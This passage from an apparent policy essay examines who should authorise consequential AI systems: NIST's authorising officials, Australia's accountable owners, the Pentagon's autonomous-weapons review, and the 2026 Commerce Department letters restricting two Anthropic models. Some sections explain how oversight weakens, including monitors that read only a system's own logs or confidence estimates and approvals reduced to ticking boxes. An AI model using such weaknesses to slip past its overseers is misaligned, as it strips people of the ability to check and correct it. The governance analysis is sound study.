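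The authoriser also needs adequate evidence, and some of it has to come from outside the AI system. Li and colleagues point out that if two different situations leave the same record inside a system, a monitor that reads only that record can't tell them apart. Suppose one of the agency's sensors freezes at a normal reading. The system's log looks the same as it would if the line were healthy, and ten more monitors reading that log would also miss the fault. A second type of sensor would reveal it, and an on-site inspection by an engineer might too.

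The authoriser should accept in writing the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards. The statement has to be specific enough for someone to challenge it, before or after it is signed. "The remaining risks are acceptable" leaves a later inquiry nothing to examine. A specific statement would be "If this type of sensor fails in heavy ice, the system may overload a line, and we accept that because manual switching fails more often."

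Conditions let an authoriser approve less than the applicant wanted. The director might have allowed the system to run alone in ordinary weather but required the night operator to confirm each switching action during an ice warning. An expiry date makes the approval lapse unless someone renews it, so a forgotten system loses its permission to run instead of keeping it until someone objects.

Someone must also be able to withdraw the authorisation early. Besides writing this power into the document, the agency must keep people who know how to run the network by hand, because without them it cannot switch the system off.

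Finally, a valid authorisation should include a record of the reasons for the decision and any dissent. The reasons let a later forum judge the decision on what the authoriser knew at the time. The dissent shows whether anyone had seen the danger. A warning can count heavily against an authoriser who ignored it and in favour of one who had a good reply to it.

An authorisation is invalid from the start if the person who signed it could not refuse, had no relevant evidence or did not know what she was approving. An approval without an expiry date may be sound when the director signs it, but it becomes less reliable as the system, the network and the staff change.

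### The American authorising official

The fullest working model of an authoriser is in the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework lets a federal agency run an information system only after a senior official has decided that the security and privacy risks are acceptable. The official has to consider risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency.

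The system owner first puts together a package for the authorising official. It contains the security and privacy plans, an executive summary, and reports from assessors who have checked whether the safeguards work. It also contains a plan of action, which lists known weaknesses with a proposed fix, the resources required and a completion date for each. The authorising official can ask for anything else she needs. If the system handles personal data, a senior privacy official reviews the package first.

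The authorising official can require the owner to fix a weakness. Assessors then retest the safeguard and add their findings to the file, leaving the original results in place. She can also accept a weakness as residual risk. A representative may do much of the analysis for her, but she cannot delegate acceptance of the risk.

If she approves the system, she signs a document that states her decision, the conditions, the expiry date and any events that should trigger a review. The owner must acknowledge the conditions and follow them, and she must check that he does. If she refuses, the system cannot start, or must stop if it is already running. She can withdraw an earlier authorisation if the owner breaks its conditions, for example by letting the monitoring lapse.

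The official has to reconsider the system when the authorisation expires. Significant changes to the system or its surroundings, new information about threats, or the arrival of a new authorising official can also trigger a new decision. A new official reviews the file and signs a new decision if she is willing to accept the risk. Under that rule, the electricity agency's new director would have had to authorise the switching system in her own name or turn it off.

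Agencies generally assign the role to a senior post. At CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the authorising official is the chief information officer. The framework's main limitation for AI is that it covers only security and privacy. An agency could follow it without checking whether the software makes good switching decisions, so a version for consequential AI would also have to require evidence about how the system performs and how it fails.

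### How approval becomes paperwork

An agency can follow this process without anyone thinking hard about the risk. This can happen under "ongoing authorisation", which lets an agency with good monitoring drop the expiry date after a full initial review. The official then looks at regular reports and acknowledges, as formally as the agency requires, that she still accepts the risk. The framework also encourages agencies to use software to assemble the authorisation package and summarise it on dashboards. These changes are reasonable, since last week's report is more useful than a three-year-old one. But together they allow an official to renew an authorisation by ticking a box when the dashboard shows no problems, and an official responsible for dozens of systems will be tempted to do so.

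The plan of action has a different weakness. Once the official accepts a flaw as residual risk, the owner no longer has to list it in the plan. The flaw stays in the assessment report, and the agency must watch for changes in the risk, but nobody has to fix the flaw by a set date. An official under pressure can therefore shorten the plan by accepting flaws.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, raised a similar concern in June 2026, when it published draft advice on AI that warned against "tick-the-box" oversight. Shankar S's reply, *Response to Consultation*, argued that a bank could adopt every practice in the draft and still be unable to show that its controls had worked for any particular decision. He is a risk adviser promoting his own framework, but the point is sound. An inquiry can tell from a complete file that people produced the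 documents, but it also needs to know whether anyone used them.

Shankar S also suggests asking whether the overseer's information depends on the system she oversees. If the dashboard repeats the system's own confidence estimate, it will indicate that it is safe to proceed whenever that estimate is high, even if the system is wrong.

Past decisions are a rough check on whether an approval process still works. If an official has signed two hundred packages and has never refused one, added a condition or sent a question back, she may not be reading them. A low refusal rate alone is weaker evidence, because owners learn what the official will reject and stop submitting it. Even then, an official who reads the packages will usually have asked some questions.

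### Australia's officials and owners

Australian federal agencies have followed a different model since 15 December 2025, when a new version of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountability*, an accountable official answers for how their agency carries out the policy as a whole, and an accountable use case owner answers for one use of AI. The owner must carry out an impact assessment, monitor the use, and revalidate the assessment when necessary.

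Every agency keeps a register with the name and email address of each owner. It includes ratings for inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards, and for residual risk. For high-risk uses, it also includes the dates of the last and next reviews. Agencies send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

This suits AI better than the American framework does for two reasons. First, it covers particular uses, which matters because the same software can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. Second, the extra duties for high-risk uses depend on the inherent risk, so an owner can't avoid them by claiming that her safeguards are good.

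But neither role comes with an explicit duty to accept or refuse the residual risk. The owner assesses her own project. If an agency decides to go ahead with a high-risk use, the accountable official must notify the Digital Transformation Agency, but this is not meant to prevent the use. Agencies may split either role among several people, and owners may delegate their tasks. The register must give the residual risk rating but need not show who accepted that risk or why.

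The Digital Transformation Agency's *10. Human-centred values* tells agencies with a high-risk use of AI to create a governance body to review it, or to use an existing one. That body could serve as the authoriser if it can refuse the use and records its reasons.

After a blackout, the families could quickly find out from an Australian register who owned the switching system, but they might not learn who had decided that the risk was acceptable. The American official's signature would identify that person, though only for security and privacy risks. An agency could combine the two by adding a field to the register for the person who accepted the residual risk, with a link to her reasons.

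### The electricity approval

Suppose the old director signed a one-page form giving the system's name and the date. The agency would then have had some parts of a valid authorisation but not others.

| Part | What the agency had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | A rule that engineers could not connect the system without the director's signature | Perhaps nothing, though refusing after a year of work would have been awkward |
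| Scope | The name of the system | Its version, its settings and the conditions in which it could run |
| Evidence | A year of tests and a committee's review | A test with a failed sensor |
| Residual risk | A signature | Any statement of the risks that remained |
| Conditions | None | For example, an operator's confirmation during ice warnings |
| Expiry | None | A renewal date, and a new decision when the director retired |
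| Withdrawal | A director who could order the system off | Anyone with the job of deciding whether to do so |
| Reasons and dissent | None on file | The director's reasons and any objections from the committee |

These gaps did not all contribute equally to the deaths. A record of reasons would have helped the families afterwards, but it would not have kept the power on. With an expiry date, the new director would have had to decide whether to renew the system's authorisation, and after several years without a fault she might well have renewed it.

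Even a written statement of residual risk might have left out the sensor, since people can't list a risk that none of them has noticed. Better evidence offered the best chance of preventing the blackout. If the agency had required a test in which each type of component failed in turn, the engineers would probably have seen the system overload a line, and the director could have decided whether to authorise the system knowing about that risk.

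### The cost of delay

People can suffer while a system awaits approval. Suppose the human operators in the old control room also made mistakes, and the new system would have prevented more blackouts than it caused. Each month of review would then have left some households without power, and perhaps led to some deaths. No inquiry would follow, because nobody could identify the victims. Officials may have to explain in public why they approved a bad system, but they rarely have to explain why they delayed a good one. A procedure that names the person who approves each system could therefore make officials too cautious.

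The European Union's experience gives this objection some support. It postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because companies would have faced much higher costs if the duties had begun before the standards existed. This shows that demanding proof of safety is expensive before anyone has agreed what the proof should look like, but it does not show how long approval would take once the standards were in place, or how many useful systems approval would hold back.

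Several kinds of approval are less burdensome than a full review of every system. A conditional approval lets the safer part of a use start at once. For example, the agency could have let the system recommend switching actions for its first winter while operators carried them out. A time-limited approval allows a trial without a permanent commitment. A tiered scheme reserves the full procedure for uses that could do serious harm, so a system that drafts the agency's newsletter needs no authoriser.

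Organisations can also share evidence. Under the American framework, an agency that wants to use a system another federal agency has already authorised can review the existing authorisation package instead of commissioning its own. The second agency's official must still sign an "authorisation to use", which accepts the risk on that agency's behalf. This avoids most of the repeated work while keeping an official there accountable for the decision.

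These measures have weaknesses. Short trials tend to miss rare failures. If a sensor fails during heavy ice about once in six years, a six-month trial has roughly a one in twelve chance of including such a failure, and almost none if it runs over the summer. A temporary approval can also become permanent in practice once the agency has let its operators go. Where lower tiers get less scrutiny, teams have a reason to split one dangerous project into several that look harmless.

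A more direct remedy for excessive caution would be to require an authoriser who refuses or postpones a use to record her reasons too, including the harm she expects from the delay. The people who would have benefited could then ask her to justify the refusal, just as the families can ask about an approval.

The delay an authorisation adds also depends on how much of the work the organisation would have done anyway. The electricity agency spent a year on tests before anyone signed anything. Writing down the remaining risks, the conditions and the reasons might have taken a few more days. Testing the system with failed sensors would have taken longer, but if the agency didn't have time for that test, it shouldn't have handed over the switching.

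## Who authorises now: autonomous weapons and frontier model release

Few uses of AI could do more harm than an autonomous weapon, or a widely available model that can break into computer systems. The US military has a formal approval procedure for autonomous weapons that requires signatures from named offices. The United States had no equivalent procedure for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, when the Commerce Department restricted two of them in June 2026.

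### The Pentagon's senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Three officials must approve it again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

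These approvals cover a particular version of the weapon. The weapon has to go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that it no longer matches what the officials approved, or if the military expects the enemy to use very different countermeasures.

Many weapons don't need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, are exempt. So are supervised autonomous systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects, not people. Under the directive, project teams should document any finding that a weapon is exempt. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it doesn't cover laboratory work or field experiments either, and at the time even the most advanced autonomous aircraft and ships were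 still experiments.

The directive also leaves out AI systems that are not weapons. Software that finds a target and recommends it to an officer might therefore never need a senior official's approval, even if the officer relies on it heavily. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole sequence from sensor to strike as a single weapon system, which would require a new definition.

Even when a weapon needs the review, the deputy secretary of defense may waive it in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Breaking Defense noted that the waiver can cover either stage or both. One official can therefore set aside an approval that otherwise requires three. A waiver is still a decision by an identified person who could have refused, so Congress can ask the deputy secretary why the need was urgent. Asking him about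 the weapon's risks may be less useful, because the officials who would have examined them may never have done so.

The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The military may have had no weapons that needed the review, or the exemptions may have covered all of them. Which is true is hard to check because the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) points out.

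### A directive under revision

The 2023 version of the directive may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* about what the update should change. The deadline fell in early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met it. The law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and to explain it, so Congress should hear of a new version even if the public does not.

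The memorandum gives conflicting signals about what a new version would do. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" but is mainly meant to speed up adoption. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later, worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

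In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law, so that the Pentagon could not change it alone (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to keep a database of failures and near misses. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text faced an uncertain path. Its prospects may have improved since then. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate text is based, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027.

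A legal requirement would not guarantee that anyone follows up after approving a weapon. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a separate memo that has less force than a directive. But the answers about monitoring are worrying for the senior review too, because a modified weapon goes back for approval only if someone notices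 the change.

Officials are mostly under pressure to approve things faster. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it assigns every hurdle in the approval process an owner and a deadline, and requires any official who rejects a request to sign an explanation. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that nobody has to justify delay. However, the five principles that ExecutiveGov lists don't require a signed explanation for an approval, so an official who is short of time can avoid writing one by approving the request.

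### Approving targets that nobody has chosen

The senior officials approve a type of weapon and leave its use in battle to commanders. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg journalists obtained the text, and NDTV carried their report. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

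These passages come from a chapter about the future and do not authorise the use of any particular weapon. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Under the doctrine, commanders also remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

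If an AI system starts an attack and the commander is responsible for it, she must have authorised it in some way. The most plausible way is a standing authorisation, which is one approval that covers a class of later actions, without anyone approving each one separately. For example, she might approve attacks on any missile launcher that the weapon finds in a certain valley over the next six hours, without knowing how many launchers there are or whether there are any.

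Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment over the use of force" requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control.

The commander has approved a description of the targets and accepted a risk of error. She has judged that anything matching the description in that valley on that day is a lawful target, and that the weapon will recognise launchers reliably enough. If the weapon destroys a launcher, she authorised that attack even though she never saw the launcher. If it mistakes a milk lorry for a launcher and destroys it, she accepted some chance of that mistake, though she didn't approve an attack on a lorry. A forum can ask how large she thought the chance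 was and why it seemed acceptable.

An attack can be wrong even when the target fits the approved description. Sparrow's surrendering soldiers are still enemy soldiers after they put down their weapons, so an approval to attack "enemy soldiers" would cover them. The commander should have excluded people who surrender, because surrender is a normal part of war. But if a family shelters beside one of the launchers in the fifth hour, her description was reasonable when she approved it and stopped being reasonable later. The time limit matters so much because she may be able to say who is likely to be in the valley this afternoon, but not who will be there in six months. A minefield is an old and extreme case of the same problem, since the person who lays it approves the injury of whoever steps on a mine for as long as the mines work.

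Others besides the commander also accepted the risk of error. Suppose the weapon misidentifies one target in 200 and attacks three targets on each mission. A commander who uses it once runs a risk of about 1.5% of at least one wrong attack, and she might reasonably accept that. Over a hundred missions, the military should expect one or two wrong attacks. No commander approved that total, but the officials who approved the weapon for use did, or should have. Questions about the error rate should therefore go to those officials, and questions about the valley, the hours and the description should go to the commander.

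Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, told a conference in 2026 that he could see AI determining what targets to hit. He said people would need confidence that AI would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. Under a standing authorisation, though, the commander's intention is only as precise as the target description she approved.

### The Geneva conference

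Some governments and campaigners think no commander should be able to give certain standing authorisations. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, discussed this in Geneva in November 2026. Anews reported that they agreed to have a group of government experts spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted countries to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

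The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately, as 163 states had urged in a UN committee a month before. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on other autonomous weapons.

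Under those rules, the commander could still send a weapon to look for missile launchers but not for soldiers. A ban on unpredictable weapons also makes sense for authorisation, because a commander can't say what she has approved if she can't predict what the weapon will attack. For now, each country decides what its commanders may approve, and US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

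### Release decisions inside AI companies

Releasing a frontier model is also a kind of standing authorisation, since the developer lets the model carry out millions of tasks that nobody at the company will look at. In the United States, the developer normally decides whether to release a model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set up an internal Safety Advisory Group to make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk, and the board can reverse the decision. Until it was rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left final deployment decisions to the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy. Both arrangements identify someone who can refuse, as the American authorising official can. But a chief executive also has to raise money, satisfy customers and keep up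 with competitors, and refusing makes all three harder.

A company can still be cautious without an outsider forcing it to be. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group, a choice that nobody in government had to approve.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to consult the government before releasing a model. According to S&P Global (2026), it directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Officials could also help choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. An official who examines a model under this framework and raises no objection has not authorised its release, because the developer didn't need permission.

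### The letters on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models it had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

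The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown considered this unprecedented, for reasons given in its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export if the user received neither the technology nor the source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access, and this suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

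On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the decision, who had prepared them, and whether other models, including ones that anyone can download, had the same dangerous capability. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who in the administration would decide.

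Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. In the letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick wrote that the department had assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong people and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. A third letter followed on 30 June. S&P Global describes the result of about two and a half weeks of negotiations as a partial reversal.

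By then Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had asked a judge to strike down the first letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said they did not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce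 Department.

Nobody disputes that Lutnick made the decision of 12 June, because his signature is on the letter. But people still disagree about whether he had the power to make it, whether he should have consulted other departments, and what persuaded him. According to the administration's account, reported by Axios, Amazon raised concerns about ways around the safeguards and Anthropic did not take them seriously. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said the process used here did not meet those standards.

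The department could have had a good reason for saying so little. If researchers had found a way to make the models write working attack code, publishing the details would have helped criminals. But the department could have explained itself without publishing them, because the four members of Congress offered to hear the evidence in a classified meeting.

The letter of 26 June is closer to an authorisation, because it permits named organisations to use a named model, and Lutnick could withdraw the permission. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. If a listed organisation misused Mythos 5 in a few years, investigators would find Lutnick's signature as quickly as they found the old director's at the electricity agency. They might have just as much trouble finding out why he signed, unless the department kept a fuller record than the letter.

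The June 2026 episode also changed the voluntary framework, because developers may no longer feel free to decline it. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners.

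This lets the government stop a release without having to approve one. If a model that officials had examined later caused a disaster, they could say that the developer had decided to release it, and the developer could say that the government had not objected. Both would be telling the truth, and the victims' families would again face the problem of many hands.

In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed with the president to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, and the companies still decide when to release their models.

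### Developers, governments and independent bodies

The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know the most about the model. They ran the tests, can see how people use the model, and can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did on 12 June. They can also keep working on a safeguard until they are satisfied with it, whereas an official who sees the model for 30 days must take much of their evidence on trust.

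However, a developer earns money from a release while most of the harm may fall on other people. A hospital whose computers go down in an AI-assisted attack has no contract with the developer and no vote on its board. Simpson and Müller's argument for public licensing seems to apply to frontier models that can find unknown flaws in other people's software. Competition makes the problem worse, because a careful company that delays a release may lose customers to a careless one.

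Governments can impose the same rule on every developer. They also have secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, and in a democracy they answer to courts and voters. But they have interests of their own. The US government is a customer of the companies it might regulate, and in early 2026 it was also in a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk. Many people will see an unexplained letter from a government in such a dispute as a punishment, though these events don't show that the letter of 12 June was one. An honest official therefore has as much reason as the company to want a published procedure.

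The Pentagon has a conflict of interest in authorising autonomous weapons because it seeks them, approves them and then uses them. The under secretaries who sign the approvals work for the defense secretary, who is telling the department to move faster.

An independent body would have no commercial or military stake in the decision. Two existing offices do some of the evaluation such a body would do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Neither is fully independent, since each is part of the department that makes the final decision. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate bill would nonetheless give the office more to do. A body can't remain independent for long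 if the people it inspects set its budget. And unless it can refuse a release, it is only an adviser, like the electricity agency's consultant.

The most convincing arrangement divides the work among three parties. The developer should first decide whether it is willing to release the model, and hand over its evidence. A separately funded body should test the claims that matter most. A public office with legal power to refuse should then decide and give its reasons. In an inquiry, the developer would answer for its evidence, the testers for their methods and the office for the risk it accepted.

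This would be slower than what happens now, and it would not cover everything. One of the questions to Lutnick was whether models that anyone can download had the same capability as Fable 5. If they did, refusing Fable 5 would have inconvenienced its customers without stopping many attackers. An authoriser can restrict only the models within its reach, so it should count only the harm a refusal would prevent rather than all the harm the model could do.

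### The concentration of power

Critics of authorisation can object that it gives a few people control over a technology that everyone else may come to need. The letter of 26 June illustrates the concern. Mythos 5 can find unknown flaws in software, which makes it valuable to anyone defending a network. Lutnick decided which organisations could have it and could remove any of them whenever he liked. A bank on the list might hesitate to criticise him, and a rival left off it would have to defend itself with a weaker tool.

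Standing authorisations for weapons raise a similar worry. An army of human soldiers contains many people who can refuse an unlawful order. If one commander's approval can send out hundreds of autonomous weapons, far fewer people have the chance to refuse, so someone who meant to use the army against his own country would have fewer people to persuade.

Power over AI is already concentrated. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the company decided who could use it, and no voter could remove its chief executive. A public authoriser would at least have to act under a law. But this doesn't show that moving the power to the government makes people safer. A government also has police, courts and an army, so it can do more damage than a company if it abuses its control over AI.

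A better reply is that a law can limit what the authoriser decides. A rule against releasing any model that fails a published test gives an official much less power than a private letter listing who may use the model. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He may be right about regulation in general, but a published test would also restrain the regulator, which addresses the objection.

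Directive 3000.09 provides another protection by requiring three officials to approve a weapon, so any one of them can block it. But each may rely on the other two to read the file. It would help if one official answered for whether the weapon works, another for whether troops can use it safely, and the third for whether the military should have it.

Neither protection helps much in an emergency. If a model is helping people to attack hospitals, the government can't wait weeks for three departments to agree. One official could sign a temporary order that would lapse after a fortnight unless another body confirmed it on the evidence. Under such a rule, the order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June, and Anthropic could have switched Fable 5 back on unless Lutnick had persuaded someone outside his department that it was still too dangerous to release.

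## Whether the name should be a person, an office or an organisation

Howard Lutnick signed the letters on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as commerce secretary, on behalf of the Commerce Department. If criminals misuse one of the models in 2032, investigators could question Lutnick, whoever is commerce secretary by then, or the department, and might get quite different answers from each.

### Six years after the signature

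In the electricity case, only the old director can remember what he was thinking when he signed. He can feel guilty about the deaths, and he had a reputation to lose, so putting his name on the approval gave him a reason to be careful. But he may be dead or too ill to talk by the time investigators find him. Even if he is well, he no longer has the agency's files, and he could never afford to compensate the families.

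The office of director continues after the director who authorised an AI system leaves. His successor can open the files, appear before an inquiry and switch the system off. However, she may feel no guilt about a decision she didn't make, and the prospect of her facing questions would have done little to make him careful when he made it.

The agency has insurance, a budget and an archive, and it could support a victim's children for twenty years. But a fine on a public agency comes out of its maintenance budget or its customers' bills, so the families would help to pay it. Its employees could also all blame "the agency" without naming anyone responsible.

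### Can an organisation be responsible?

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right, partly because a group can hold a view that most of its members reject.

Suppose the three members of the agency's safety committee all agree that the system is safe only if the sensors work in ice and the spare line can carry the extra load.

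| Member | Do the sensors work in ice? | Can the spare line carry the load? | Is the system safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The members will reject the system by two to one if they vote on whether it is safe, but they will approve it if they vote on the two technical questions and accept the conclusion that follows from the answers. A committee that has to give reasons and keep its decisions consistent with earlier ones will often use the second method, so it will sometimes approve a system that most of its members think is dangerous.

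List and Pettit hold that any agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has control over which one it takes. An agency can meet the first two conditions if it has a procedure for raising safety concerns and weighing the evidence. Control is harder to attribute to it, since an engineer connects the system to the breakers. List and Pettit reply with the example of a sealed flask of boiling water. One molecule cracks the glass, but the heat of the water makes it almost certain that some molecule will. Similarly, once the agency has approved the system, its procedures ensure that if one engineer doesn't connect it, another will.

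There is also a practical reason for blaming organisations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a prosecution for manslaughter collapsed in 1990 because there was too little evidence against any one senior manager. If people could blame only individuals in such cases, some of the responsibility would fall on no one, and others would have an incentive to set up organisations that escape responsibility in the same way.

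The philosopher Manuel Velasquez denied that corporations can be morally responsible at all. He warned that people who blame the corporation may be satisfied with that and let the individuals who did wrong escape. A parliamentary commission found something similar in British banks after the 2008 financial crisis. It concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making", in words quoted in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). (The authority supervises banks and insurers.)

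List and Pettit argue that an organisation can be fully responsible while the people who designed its procedures, voted for the decision or carried it out remain responsible for their own parts. This is right in principle, but an agency that has compensated the families may never have to find out who did what. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which individuals will be accountable. British financial regulation, American company law and the British civil service each have a way of doing this.

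### Senior managers in British finance

The Senior Managers Regime has applied to British banks since March 2016. It grew out of the same commission's report, which argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Regulators must approve the most senior people in a firm before they start work. Each must have a statement of responsibilities listing the duties she answers for. The firm also maps how these duties fit together, so that a regulator can look for gaps.

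The Prudential Regulation Authority explains that some duties come with a particular post. For example, the chief of operations is responsible for the firm's internal technology. Firms must assign other duties, such as responsibility for the firm's approach to outsourcing, to one of their senior managers. So if a bank's AI system wrongly froze thousands of accounts, the bank should already know which manager has to explain it.

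Under a separate rule, the duty of responsibility, a regulator can punish a manager only if it shows that the firm broke a requirement, that she was responsible at the time for the part of the business where it happened, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. A manager who took sensible precautions therefore can't be punished under this rule, even if the precautions failed. Parliament first voted to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but reversed this in 2016.

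In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly.

The government now wants to halve the burden of the wider scheme, which also makes firms certify every year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded that several of the legal requirements create work without improving conduct. A first set of changes mostly took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, is the other regulator that runs the regime.)

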